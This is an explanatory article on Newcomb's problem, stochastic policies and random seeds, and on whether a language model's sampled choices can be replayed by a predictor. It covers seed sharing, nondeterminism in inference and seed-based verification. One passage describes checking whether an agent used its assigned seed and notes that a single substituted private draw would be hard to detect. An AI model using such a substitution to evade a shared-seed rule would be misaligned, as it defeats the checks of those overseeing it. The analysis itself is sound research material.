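# Stochastic policies, random seeds and what a predictor may know about an agent's randomness

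## Newcomb's problem and the agent that flips a coin

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain of the outcome. A player faces two boxes, and the contents of one depend on an earlier prediction of the player's choice. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers have argued about it ever since, and machine-learning researchers later took it up, partly because a computer program can actually be in the player's position, since anyone with a copy of the program has a good way to predict what it will do. The accuracy of that prediction depends on what the predictor knows about the program's random choices, which most statements of the problem don't specify.

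### The two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, one box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the player chooses, a predictor examines the player and forecasts the choice. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves that box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. After that, nobody touches the boxes. The player knows these rules and knows that the predictor has an excellent record.

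| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory rates an act by the outcome one should expect on learning that the agent has done it. If a player takes one box, the predictor probably foresaw it, so one-boxing is evidence that the million is there. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates the expected payoffs when the predictor is right with probability R whichever way the player chooses. One-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At R = 0.9, that is $900,000 against $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R is above 0.5005, which is barely better than guessing.

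Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and the player's choice can't change that. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column of the table, so the theory recommends it.

Martin Gardner presented the problem to readers of *Scientific American* in July 1973 and received many letters. For the follow-up, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave the column to Nozick, who counted the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine readers would take one box and 37 would take both. Five recommended some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four thought that no such predictor could exist. The doubters' arguments, as Nozick reported them, were mostly about free will and the limits of physics. A more modest objection, which requires no view on free will, is that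 the player could decide by flipping a coin.

### Policies, seeds and private draws

An action is what the agent does on one occasion, here taking one box or taking both. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Newcomb's problem has one situation and two actions, so the probability of taking one box, p, describes the whole policy. The agent always one-boxes if p = 1 and always two-boxes if p = 0. A policy is stochastic if it gives more than one action a positive probability, which here means that p is between 0 and 1. An agent that follows a stochastic policy randomizes, or mixes.

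A program that randomizes usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which uses ordinary arithmetic to produce output that looks patternless. The random seed is the number that starts the generator, and it fixes every draw that follows. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From the seed 7, its first five numbers are 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. If the program one-boxes on numbers below 8, its first five choices are one box, one box, both, both, both. Anyone who runs the same generator from 7 gets the same five choices. Real generators hide the pattern far better, but the same seed still produces the same numbers. A program can also take its random numbers from physical noise in the hardware, in which case there is no seed to copy.

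An agent's randomness is private with respect to a particular predictor if that predictor cannot see or reproduce the agent's random draws. A pseudo-random draw is private if the predictor lacks the seed, and a coin toss is not private if the predictor can foresee how the coin will land. Neal gives the example of a player who could resolve to take one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She has probably never added them up, so the result is as unpredictable to her as a coin toss, but a predictor who can follow her thoughts and has her phone number can work it out.

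### How a program can face a real predictor

The predictor in Newcomb's problem would be hard to build for human players. Neal argues that statistics about groups could give moderate accuracy (philosophy graduate students probably lean one way, for example), but that near-perfect accuracy would take a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already called simulation the best method of prediction. The predictor makes a replica of the player, puts it in a replica of the player's predicament, and watches what it does. Nobody can do this with a person, and Neal adds that quantum mechanics rules out an exact copy even in principle, and that an inexact copy may miss fine details on which some people's choices depend.

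A program can be replicated by copying its file, since digital computers, as Neal notes, allow duplication by design. If the program's surroundings are also artificial, a predictor can run the copy in the same surroundings on a faster machine and see its choice before the original chooses. Neal adds the condition that nothing, such as a video feed, may reach the program from outside. A copy behaves like the original only when it receives the same inputs. Random draws are also inputs, so a predictor who copies the program and its surroundings but not its draws lacks the input that determines the choice.

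Instead of running the program, the predictor may read the weights, the numbers that training has set inside a neural network. If the network maps a situation directly to action probabilities and the program then makes one draw, the weights are enough to compute p exactly, but they contain no information about the draw's outcome. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, base their version of Newcomb's problem on this distinction: an AI system can act at least pseudo-randomly while anyone with the source code can predict the probabilities behind its choices. They concede that extracting exact probabilities from code may not be feasible, but the predictor can always estimate them by running the program many times and counting the results. By the usual sampling formula, 10,000 runs of a program with p = 1/2 give p to within about one percentage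 point.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) argues that artificial agents can almost always randomize independently in practice, because an adversary would need more than the source code to predict their choices. For a pseudo-random agent, the adversary would also need the seed or other information sufficient to reconstruct the generator's state.

### Two coins

Suppose the agent is a program with p = 1/2 and private randomness. The predictor runs a perfect copy of the program in a perfect copy of the room. The predictor cannot reproduce the agent's random draw, so the copy makes a new one. This is called fresh-seed simulation, and it makes the simulated and real actions independent given the policy.

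There are four cases, each with probability 1/4. If the copy and the agent both one-box, the agent gets $1,000,000. If the copy one-boxes and the agent two-boxes, the agent gets $1,001,000. If the copy two-boxes and the agent one-boxes, the agent gets nothing. If both two-box, the agent gets $1,000. The predictor is wrong in the second and third cases, which is half the time, even though there is nothing wrong with the copy.

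Perhaps the predictor should drop the simulation and try something cleverer. A short derivation shows how little this can help. Let s be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. It may depend on p, on the weights, on the agent's whole history, on anything except the private draw. Given the policy, then, forecast and action are independent, and the predictor is right with probability

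sp + (1 − s)(1 − p).

The predictor's expected accuracy is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can never exceed the larger of the two. The predictor reaches that maximum by always forecasting the more likely action. Simulating the agent with a fresh seed, which makes s = p, is less accurate for every p strictly between 0 and 1 except 1/2.

| p | Accuracy of a fresh-seed simulation | Best accuracy any predictor can reach |
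|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 98.02% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The predictor can be 100% accurate only if p is exactly 0 or 1, meaning the agent does not randomize. It is therefore inconsistent to assume both that the predictor is always right and that the agent may use private randomness, unless we also assume that the agent never uses it.

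The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Newcomb's Problem* describes a hypothetical predictor that has made 67 predictions without a mistake. If just ten of those 67 players had tossed a private fair coin, and the predictor could not foresee the results, the chance of such a record would have been at most 1 in 1,024. The record is therefore good evidence that either hardly any earlier player tossed a coin or the predictor can foresee coin tosses. The record alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the two have very different consequences for the next player who brings a coin.

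The trouble remains with a less accurate predictor, even though the evidential argument needs only R above 0.5005, as an example of Neal's shows. Half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly, forecasts one box for everybody in the first group and two for everybody in the second, and is right 80% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. From outside this looks like a proper Newcomb problem with R = 0.8. But a player in the first group who knows her own p can work out that the forecast was one box and that the million is there however her coin lands. If she one-boxes the predictor is certainly right, and if she two-boxes it is certainly wrong. Her action is no longer evidence about the box, so once she has settled on her policy, the evidential argument gives her no reason to one-box. (This leaves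 open whether p = 0.8 was a sensible policy to settle on.) Neal's repair is to require only that, before her coin lands and whatever else she knows, she should expect the predictor to be right with probability R. In the example she does expect that, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

One can make the predictor infallible by assumption. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) models Newcomb's problem as a small probabilistic program that draws the action and the prediction separately, each with even odds, and then conditions on the two being equal. In effect, this discards the half of the runs in which they differ. That is legitimate as probability theory, but someone who builds the environment and has to pay every player cannot discard those runs.

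### What the problem has to specify

So Newcomb's problem is incomplete until it includes a rule for players who randomize. Nozick saw this in 1969 and added a note, which Neal cites, saying that the predictor does not put the million in the box if the player randomizes. By the 1974 column, Nozick had moved this rule into the main statement of the problem, though in parentheses.

Neal observes that players of the standard problem typically have no reason to randomize, and that at worst the discussion does not apply to the few who do. This seems reasonable for people, but many learning algorithms randomize by design, including two common kinds that Bell and colleagues study. An ε-greedy agent picks what looks like the best action most of the time and another action with a small probability ε. A softmax agent gives every action some positive probability, and a larger one to actions that have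 yielded higher rewards. While either kind is still exploring, its p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Randomizing also helps in some problems. In *Death in Damascus*, which *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* also treats, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he expects to find the traveller. A random source that Death cannot predict gives the traveller some chance of escape.

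Three rules are the main candidates for filling the gap:

- Under a shared seed, the predictor runs the agent with the same random draws and so sees the action that the agent will take.
- Under prediction of the probabilities alone, the predictor knows p but not the draw, and decides on the strength of p whether to fill the box.
- Under a penalty on mixing, the environment pays a policy less because it randomizes, as Nozick's note does by leaving the opaque box empty.

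The wiki entry's alternative to Nozick's clause lets the predictor foresee coin flips, which makes it a version of the shared seed. Bell and colleagues instead assume that the predictor predicts the agent's probabilities, which they think is more realistic for AI.

A little notation makes the rules comparable. Write M for the $1,000,000 and K for the $1,000, so that the four payoffs are 0, K, M and M + K. The fill function f(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box when the agent takes one box with probability p. The agent takes the opaque box whatever it does, so it collects M whenever the predictor has filled that box; it collects K whenever it takes both. Its expected payoff is therefore (derivation)

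f(p) × M + (1 − p) × K.

If the predictor makes no mistakes about policies, Nozick's rule gives the fill function f(1) = 1 and f(p) = 0 for every other p. In Aaronson's blog post *Dude, It's Like You Read My Mind*, the predictor fills the box with the same probability p that the player one-boxes, so f(p) = p. A predictor that simulates the agent once with a fresh seed has the same fill function. Under any fill function, moving from p = 0 to p = 1 costs the agent $1,000 through the second term of the formula, and the amount the agent gains in return depends only on f.

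## Predictors that share the agent's random seed

A predictor that shares the agent's seed has everything that determines the agent's choice: the program, the observation the agent will receive, and the seed. The program is a function g that takes an observation o and a seed s and returns an action g(o, s). This function is deterministic, so the agent looks random only to someone who lacks s. If all seeds are equally likely, the probability p of one-boxing is the share of seeds for which g returns "one box". The predictor computes g(o, s) with the same o and s that the agent will use, then fills the opaque box if the result is "one box" and leaves it empty otherwise.

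Game theorists use the same construction. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies games in which each player submits a program that can run the other players' programs. The programs are deterministic and take their random numbers as input, so a program that simulates another chooses the numbers the simulated copy gets. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the action the opponent will draw, as a shared seed does, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probabilities. The paper's example is a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. A player with pure-strategy simulation beats it in every game, and a player with mixed-strategy simulation learns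 nothing useful.

With a human player, the predictor would need something like the thought simulation Neal describes, which has to include her physical surroundings and perhaps the flight of any coin she tosses.

### Newcomb's problem with a shared seed

Suppose the seed determines a number u, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent takes one box exactly when u is below p. If u is below p, the predictor sees this and fills the box, and the agent collects M. Otherwise the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and collects K. The other two payoffs, $1,001,000 and nothing, never occur. The expected payoff of the policy is therefore (derivation)

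V(p) = pM + (1 − p)K.

The expected payoff rises by $9,990 for each percentage point of p, so the best policy is p = 1, which earns $1,000,000 every time. An agent that flips a fair coin earns $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half, an average of $500,500.

With a shared seed, the predictor is right every time, whatever p is. Perfect accuracy was impossible when the agent randomized with private draws. The evidential argument also still applies. In Neal's example from the previous section, a player with p = 0.8 who knew her own policy learned nothing about the box from her action. With a shared seed, she learns from one-boxing that the box is full and from two-boxing that it is empty, even if she knows p exactly.

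The recommendation of causal decision theory may change as well. Neal argues that if a simulation of a player's thoughts is conscious, someone deliberating about the boxes cannot tell whether she is the player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be full or empty, and Neal concludes that causal decision theory then recommends taking one box. This argument depends on functionalism, the contested view that conscious experience depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of.

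In Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p gets the same average payoff whether the predictor shares its seed or simulates it with a fresh one, because the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p in both cases. The agent receives M whenever that box is full and K whenever it takes both boxes, so the correlation between action and prediction doesn't affect the average. It does in problems that pay for a match or mismatch between the two, such as rock-paper-scissors.

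### Why randomizing cannot help

The conclusion that some deterministic policy is best does not depend on Newcomb's payoffs (derivation). Fix a seed s. The program then gives one definite action in each situation, so it is a deterministic policy; call it d(s). Drawing a seed amounts to drawing one of these policies in a lottery, where seed s comes up with probability w(s). Let U(d) be the expected reward of an agent that follows the deterministic policy d in an environment that has responded to d. The predictor sees d(s), and the environment responds to d(s) and nothing else, so the expected reward of the randomizing program is

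V = Σ w(s) × U(d(s)), summed over all seeds.

V is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed its largest term. At least one seed therefore gives a policy whose reward is V or more, and a program that always uses that seed does at least as well as one that draws a seed at random. Randomizing does worse than the best policy in the lottery unless all the policies in it are equally good.

In Newcomb's problem, the lottery is between two policies, worth M and K, and p only sets the odds between them. In *Death in Damascus*, both deterministic policies lead the traveller to Death, so every lottery between them does too. With a shared seed, the traveller loses the chance of escape that a private coin would have offered.

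The proof has two main premises. One is that the environment reacts only to the realized deterministic policy, not to the probability that the seed would select it. An example from Kovařík and colleagues illustrates what happens when this premise fails. Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot that acts for Bob. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each, and if it defects, Bob gains Alice's $100,000. Alice can also decline, in which case neither gains anything, or pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first and see the action it will draw. Kovařík and colleagues remark that if Bob is certain she can do this, he may as well use a deterministic robot, since randomizing "confers no benefit".

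But suppose Alice knows the robot's odds beforehand and pays for the simulation only when it is worth the fee (derivation). Trusting a robot that defects 1.9% of the time costs her $1,900 on average, which is less than the $2,000 fee, so she doesn't run the simulation. Bob then earns 0.981 × $20,000 + 0.019 × $100,000 = $21,520 on average, against $20,000 from a robot that always cooperates. The proof no longer applies because Alice's decision whether to simulate depended on the probabilities, even though the simulation itself would have been perfect.

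The other premise is that the agent has no private source of randomness. If the program uses one in addition to the seed, fixing the seed still leaves a stochastic policy, and the sum above is no longer an average over deterministic policies.

A pseudo-random generator's state changes with each draw, so even with a fixed seed the program may act differently on its first and second visits to situations that look the same. The deterministic policies in the lottery must therefore be allowed to depend on how many steps have passed. An agent that cannot count its visits might do worse without the generator, because the generator's changing state served as a count.

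### An ordinary Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, usually models the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, in which rewards and the next situation depend only on the present situation and the action taken. Bell and colleagues note in a footnote that most versions of Newcomb's problem fit this model. In those versions the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy R, and the agent has no randomness that the environment cannot predict. The odds of each payoff then depend only on R and the action taken, not on the policy. A learning algorithm therefore faces an ordinary slot machine with two arms. A shared seed makes R = 1, so one arm always pays M and the other always pays K. Every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, so the footnote is consistent with the lottery argument.

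Bell and colleagues study a wider class, Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and transitions may also depend on the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the box is full with probability p, the agent's probability of one-boxing, whichever action the agent draws. One-boxing is therefore worth more to an agent that does it more often. They consider this version more realistic for AI because a program's source code reveals its probabilities. This reasoning assumes a predictor who has the code but not the seed, which fits a competitor who has obtained a copy of the program. A developer who runs the agent and the environment on the same machine has both the code and the seed, and can fill the box based on either the agent's probabilities or the action it draws.

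The lottery argument also covers some environments that aren't ordinary Markov decision processes. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, built environments that simulate the agent in situations other than its actual one. In one of them, a button appears on a quarter of the turns, and the agent gets +1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the environment simulates a copy of the agent with a button present, and gives the agent −1 if the copy pushes it and +1 if it doesn't. The reward on a turn without a button therefore depends on the agent's policy and not on its action. An agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. If the agent pushes with probability q and the copies share its random draws, the average is 0.5 − q (derivation), so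 the best policy is again deterministic.

### Adversaries in online algorithms

Computer scientists proved a closely related theorem in the early 1990s. An online algorithm handles requests one at a time, with no information about later ones. In paging, a standard example, a computer keeps, say, 100 pages of data in fast memory and must remove one whenever a program requests a page that isn't there. An algorithm has competitive ratio c if, on every sequence of requests, its cost is at most c times the lowest cost achievable in hindsight, plus a constant. Because this must hold for every sequence, we can imagine that an adversary picks the requests.

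Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, define a randomized algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic algorithms, the same lottery as above. How much the lottery helps depends on the adversary, and they consider three types.

| Adversary | What it knows when it picks a request | How it serves the requests itself |
|---|---|---|
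| Oblivious | The algorithm's description | Optimally, in hindsight |
| Adaptive online | The description and the algorithm's past answers | Immediately, before the algorithm answers |
| Adaptive offline | The description and the algorithm's past answers | Optimally, after the last request |

The oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but not its coin flips, so randomization helps a great deal against it. In the paging example, the best randomized algorithm has a ratio of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, about 5.2, while no deterministic algorithm gets below 100. Randomization gives no advantage against the adaptive offline adversary, because Ben-David and colleagues prove that if a randomized algorithm achieves some ratio against it, a deterministic algorithm achieves that ratio too.

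In the 1994 definition, this strongest adversary sees only past answers, though later writers sometimes describe it as knowing all the coin flips. For an adversary who has the seed, the lottery argument is enough to show that randomizing doesn't help (derivation). If every deterministic algorithm fails to achieve a ratio, this adversary can pick a bad sequence for each seed, so the average is bad too. The theorem is stronger because it shows that randomizing doesn't help even against an adversary who cannot foresee the next flip.

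The proof treats the requests and answers as a game between two players. The requester wins by reaching a position where the algorithm's cost, divided by the best cost, exceeds the permitted ratio. If the requester had a strategy that beat every deterministic algorithm, it would also win on average against any random choice among them, so no randomized algorithm could achieve the ratio. Therefore, if some randomized algorithm achieves it, the requester has no winning strategy. The answerer can then meet each request with an answer that keeps the requester from winning, and these answers make up a deterministic algorithm that achieves the ratio.

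Such a deterministic algorithm may exist without being computable. Ben-David and colleagues cite a result of Deng and Mahajan, who constructed a game with a computable randomized strategy of ratio 1 but no computable deterministic strategy of any fixed ratio. With a shared seed in one fixed environment, the deterministic alternative is the original program with its seed frozen, so it is always computable, although finding a good seed may take work. *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020) shows that the theorem need not hold when the two-player setting is replaced by a distributed one.

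### How an implementation can break the rule

A predictor that has the agent's seed can reliably forecast the agent's actions only if its random number generator also stays in step with the agent's. The toy program of the previous section, which one-boxes on numbers below 8, drew 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10 and so chose one, one, both, both, both. If the simulation uses up one extra draw at the start, it works with 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5 and forecasts one, both, both, both, one, getting the second and fifth choices wrong. With a good generator, draws that are out of step are practically independent, so a predictor that has the seed but is out of step does no better than one that simulates with a fresh seed.

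Simulation alone can cause this fault. If the agent and its copy both draw from one global random number generator, the copy uses up the number the agent would have received. Alexander and colleagues suggest that every copy instead read from a read-only pool of random numbers generated in advance. They call a class of agents semi-deterministic if any two copies that have had identical training within one run of a program also act identically in that run. Identical training matters for agents that learn, since a copy that has missed one update is a different program. They note that a program's behaviour can also depend on the time of day and on global variables. They also describe agents that read and write a common file, so that simulating an agent changes the file and therefore the real agent's behaviour.

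The simulated agent's input can also differ from the real agent's. Suppose the simulated agent sees a slightly different room and one-boxes with probability 0.6, while the real agent does so with probability 0.5. Both use the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one-box if it is below their own probability. They then disagree only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which is 10% of the time.

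With more than two actions, how often the agent and its copy agree depends heavily on how the program turns random numbers into choices (derivation). Suppose the agent chooses evenly among actions 1 to 10 and its copy evenly among actions 2 to 11, so that only a tenth of the probability has moved. A common method lays the actions end to end along the interval from 0 to 1 and picks the one on which u lands. With the same u, the copy always picks the action one higher than the agent's, so they never agree, whereas two independent draws would agree 9% of the time.

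Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, analyse a method that avoids this. Each action i has its own shared random number u(i), and each party picks the action with the smallest −ln(u(i)) / p(i), where p(i) is the probability that party gives to action i. A u(i) very close to 1 favours action i for both parties, so their choices tend to coincide. Let D be the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Daliri and colleagues prove that the parties agree with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D). Parties who could communicate would reach 1 − D. In the example with ten actions, D is 0.1, and the method gives agreement of 9/11, or about 82%, compared with 90% with communication. A shared-seed predictor can therefore tolerate small differences in input if its designer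 chose the sampling method to allow for them. Errors in simulation can also restore a reason to randomize, which Neal finds may be a player's best option when the predictor relies on several somewhat unreliable simulations.

A predictor that shares the agent's seed loses the most accuracy when the agent has a second source of randomness. Suppose the program uses the seed to choose between two options, then switches to the other option if a private fair coin lands heads. Each option then has probability 1/2 whatever the seed is (derivation), so one private bit is enough to make the seed useless to the predictor. In practice, the second source might be hardware noise, or exploration noise that the training code draws from a separate generator.

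In Cooper and colleagues' program games, each program receives a private list of random numbers as well as a shared one. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's action depends on its private list (a consequence of Rice's theorem), so they check instead whether the program reads the list. If it does, the simulation returns a special symbol in place of an action, and the other players' programs can punish the program that triggered it. This check also flags a program that reads a private number but doesn't use it.

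## Whether a language model's random choices can be replayed

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network takes the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A separate piece of code, the sampler, then draws one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the sampler as a deterministic function of the next-token probabilities and one random number between 0 and 1. A language model is then a program g(o, s) of the kind the previous section described, where o is the text it receives and s is the seed for the sampler's random numbers.

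### From a random number to a token

Suppose a model that faces Newcomb's problem has written "I will take" and gives the next token a probability of 0.6 of being "one", 0.3 of being "both" and 0.1 of being "neither". Under inverse sampling, the end-to-end method from the previous section, "one" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.6, "both" covers 0.6 to 0.9, and "neither" covers 0.9 to 1. If the generator produces 0.72, the model writes "both". Anyone with the same probabilities and the same 0.72 also gets "both".

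The Gumbel-max method gives each token its own random number u, converts it into noise with the formula −ln(−ln u), adds the noise to the logit, and picks the token with the highest total. In this example the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Logit | Random number | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.48 | −0.99 |
| both | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.7 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
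| neither | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −1.94 |

The model again writes "both", and over many draws each token comes up with its stated probability. This rule is algebraically equivalent to the one Daliri and colleagues analysed, so small errors in the probabilities seldom change the choice. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern inference engines (the programs that run trained models for users) sample this way because it is faster on graphics processors (GPUs).

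The operator sets the temperature, which multiplies the noise. At temperature 1 the model writes "one" 60% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 78%, and at 2 it falls to 47%. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the sampler takes the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding) and the model always writes "one". The temperature is therefore part of the agent's policy, and a predictor that has only the weights doesn't know p.

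Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* why a seed should be enough to replay a whole text. Two copies of a model with the same weights, software, input and generator state compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and write the same token. They then start the next token in identical states, so their texts match to the end. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that loads GPT-2, a small older model, twice on an ordinary processor and checks that both copies sample the same tokens. Their argument assumes that the same input always produces the same logits, which is often untrue on a busy server.

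### Why the same seed can give different text

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab blog post by Horace He and colleagues, reports 102 different results from adding the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders.

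Horace He and colleagues show that a language model's output varies mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When a batch is small, the GPU routines may split each long sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition and can change the result. The more common explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. When the researchers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so a predictor with the agent's weights, prompt and seed may still not know it.

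Hardware also affects whether a model's output can be replayed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Outputs diverged much less when the model computed with 32-bit numbers than with the 16-bit format BF16, which keeps fewer digits. Karvonen and colleagues add that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, other requests in the batch can affect which ones it passes through.

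### How often replays match

Horace He and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Since no text made up more than 7.8% of the total, two runs picked at random would match in full at most 7.8% of the time (derivation), even though the sampler used no random numbers.

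A replay is much less likely to match the whole of a long answer than a short one. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, first one at a time and then in changing batches, with 512 tokens per answer. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately, because each new token depends on everything written before it.

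Karvonen and colleagues study replay with a known seed as a way to check whether a company runs the model it advertises. The verifier feeds the company's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the shared seed should have produced at each position. In tests of three open-weight models at temperature 1, on answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts, more than 98% of tokens matched.

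A predictor can't expect to reach that figure, because it has to write the whole text itself. The verifier always continues from the company's own earlier tokens, so one mismatch doesn't affect the tokens after it. If 2% of tokens mismatched independently, a replay of 100 tokens would match in full only 13% of the time (derivation). That estimate is probably too low when both runs use the same hardware, given how long the texts in the other two experiments agreed.

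The verifier's method can, however, show afterwards whether an agent used its assigned seed. Karvonen and colleagues ran a model with the wrong seed and measured the probability that their score ranked a wrong-seed sample as more suspicious than an honest one. It was 0.57 with one token, where 0.5 is guessing, 0.98 with 30 tokens and 0.9999 with 100. Someone who enforces a shared-seed rule could therefore catch an agent that draws all its tokens from private randomness, but a single substituted draw at the decisive moment would be much harder to establish.

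Different models can also share random numbers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses shared numbers to compare models on benchmarks, and reaches the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples than when each model draws its own. A predictor that has only a similar model, such as an earlier version of the agent, could run it with the agent's random numbers, but the two models might still choose differently.

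### What exact replay costs

He and colleagues propose rewriting the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary routines, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Identical output is guaranteed only if the hardware and software stay the same, so a different GPU may still give different text.

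vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference engines, have since adopted the approach. Gond and colleagues measured SGLang's deterministic mode and found that it lowered throughput by 24% to 36% when the server worked through a long queue of requests. In a small test with 11 simultaneous requests, of which only one needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch slowed from 931 tokens per second to 415.

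Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then checks them in blocks of a fixed size, so that the order of addition in the check never changes. If the check produces a different token, the system discards the original token and everything after it, then continues from the checked version. In the same 11-request test it reached 911 tokens per second. In the worst workload they tried, where every request needed a reproducible answer, it recomputed about 11% of the tokens.

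The random numbers need similar care. As the previous section described, a predictor with the right seed goes wrong if its generator is one draw out of step. The same problem arises when servers move requests around, and *CoRun* (2026), which describes another deterministic system, notes that a request must keep its random number when it moves within the batch. SGLang's sampler solves this by computing the Gumbel noise from the seed with a hash function, so the same input and seed always give the same token. *Vosti* (2026) argues that reproducible routines and samplers are still not enough, because the server also divides up prompts, reuses stored computations and sometimes guesses several tokens ahead, any of which can change the result. All this work concerns text. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists several such schemes for language models but reports no known scheme that has been evaluated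 for text-to-image models.

### From one token to a different action

Two answers about Feynman that describe Queens differently are equally good. But an agent's text also contains its actions, where a small difference can matter a lot. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. If it writes "lookup_order", the software around the model fetches the order, and if it writes "escalate_case", a human takes over. The two runs then receive different information, and their later steps have little in common.

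A model that reasons at length before it picks a box is exposed to the same problem, since an early difference may lead its reasoning to the other conclusion. Let d be the probability that the replay departs from the original before the choice. If the two choices are independent after that (which is pessimistic, as the runs still share some random numbers), the predictor is right with probability (derivation)

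1 − d × 2p(1 − p).

With d = 0.2, the predictor is right 90% of the time about an agent with p = 1/2 and 99.6% of the time about one with p = 0.99. An agent that nearly always reaches the same conclusion is easy to predict even when its wording is hard to predict. The errors don't change the average payoff in Newcomb's problem, but in *Death in Damascus* the traveller who picks each city half the time would now escape 10% of the time.

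Replay is even harder when the agent uses tools. A web page may change between the simulated run and the real one, a database may have a new entry, or a slow connection may trigger a retry. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the tools' replies and playing them back. This works for investigating a past run, but a predictor has to forecast the choice before there are any replies to record, so it needs control over what the tools will return. A developer who builds a simulated environment has that control, but nobody has it on the open internet, where the simulated run may also change things itself, for instance by issuing the refund.

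### Randomness that the model makes or fetches

An agent can also try to randomize in its own writing. It might write down a string of arbitrary digits, add them up and take one box if the sum is even. At temperature zero the string isn't random. At higher temperatures the sampler uses the seed to draw every token of the string, so a predictor with the seed can reproduce the string, and therefore the choice, by replaying the run exactly.

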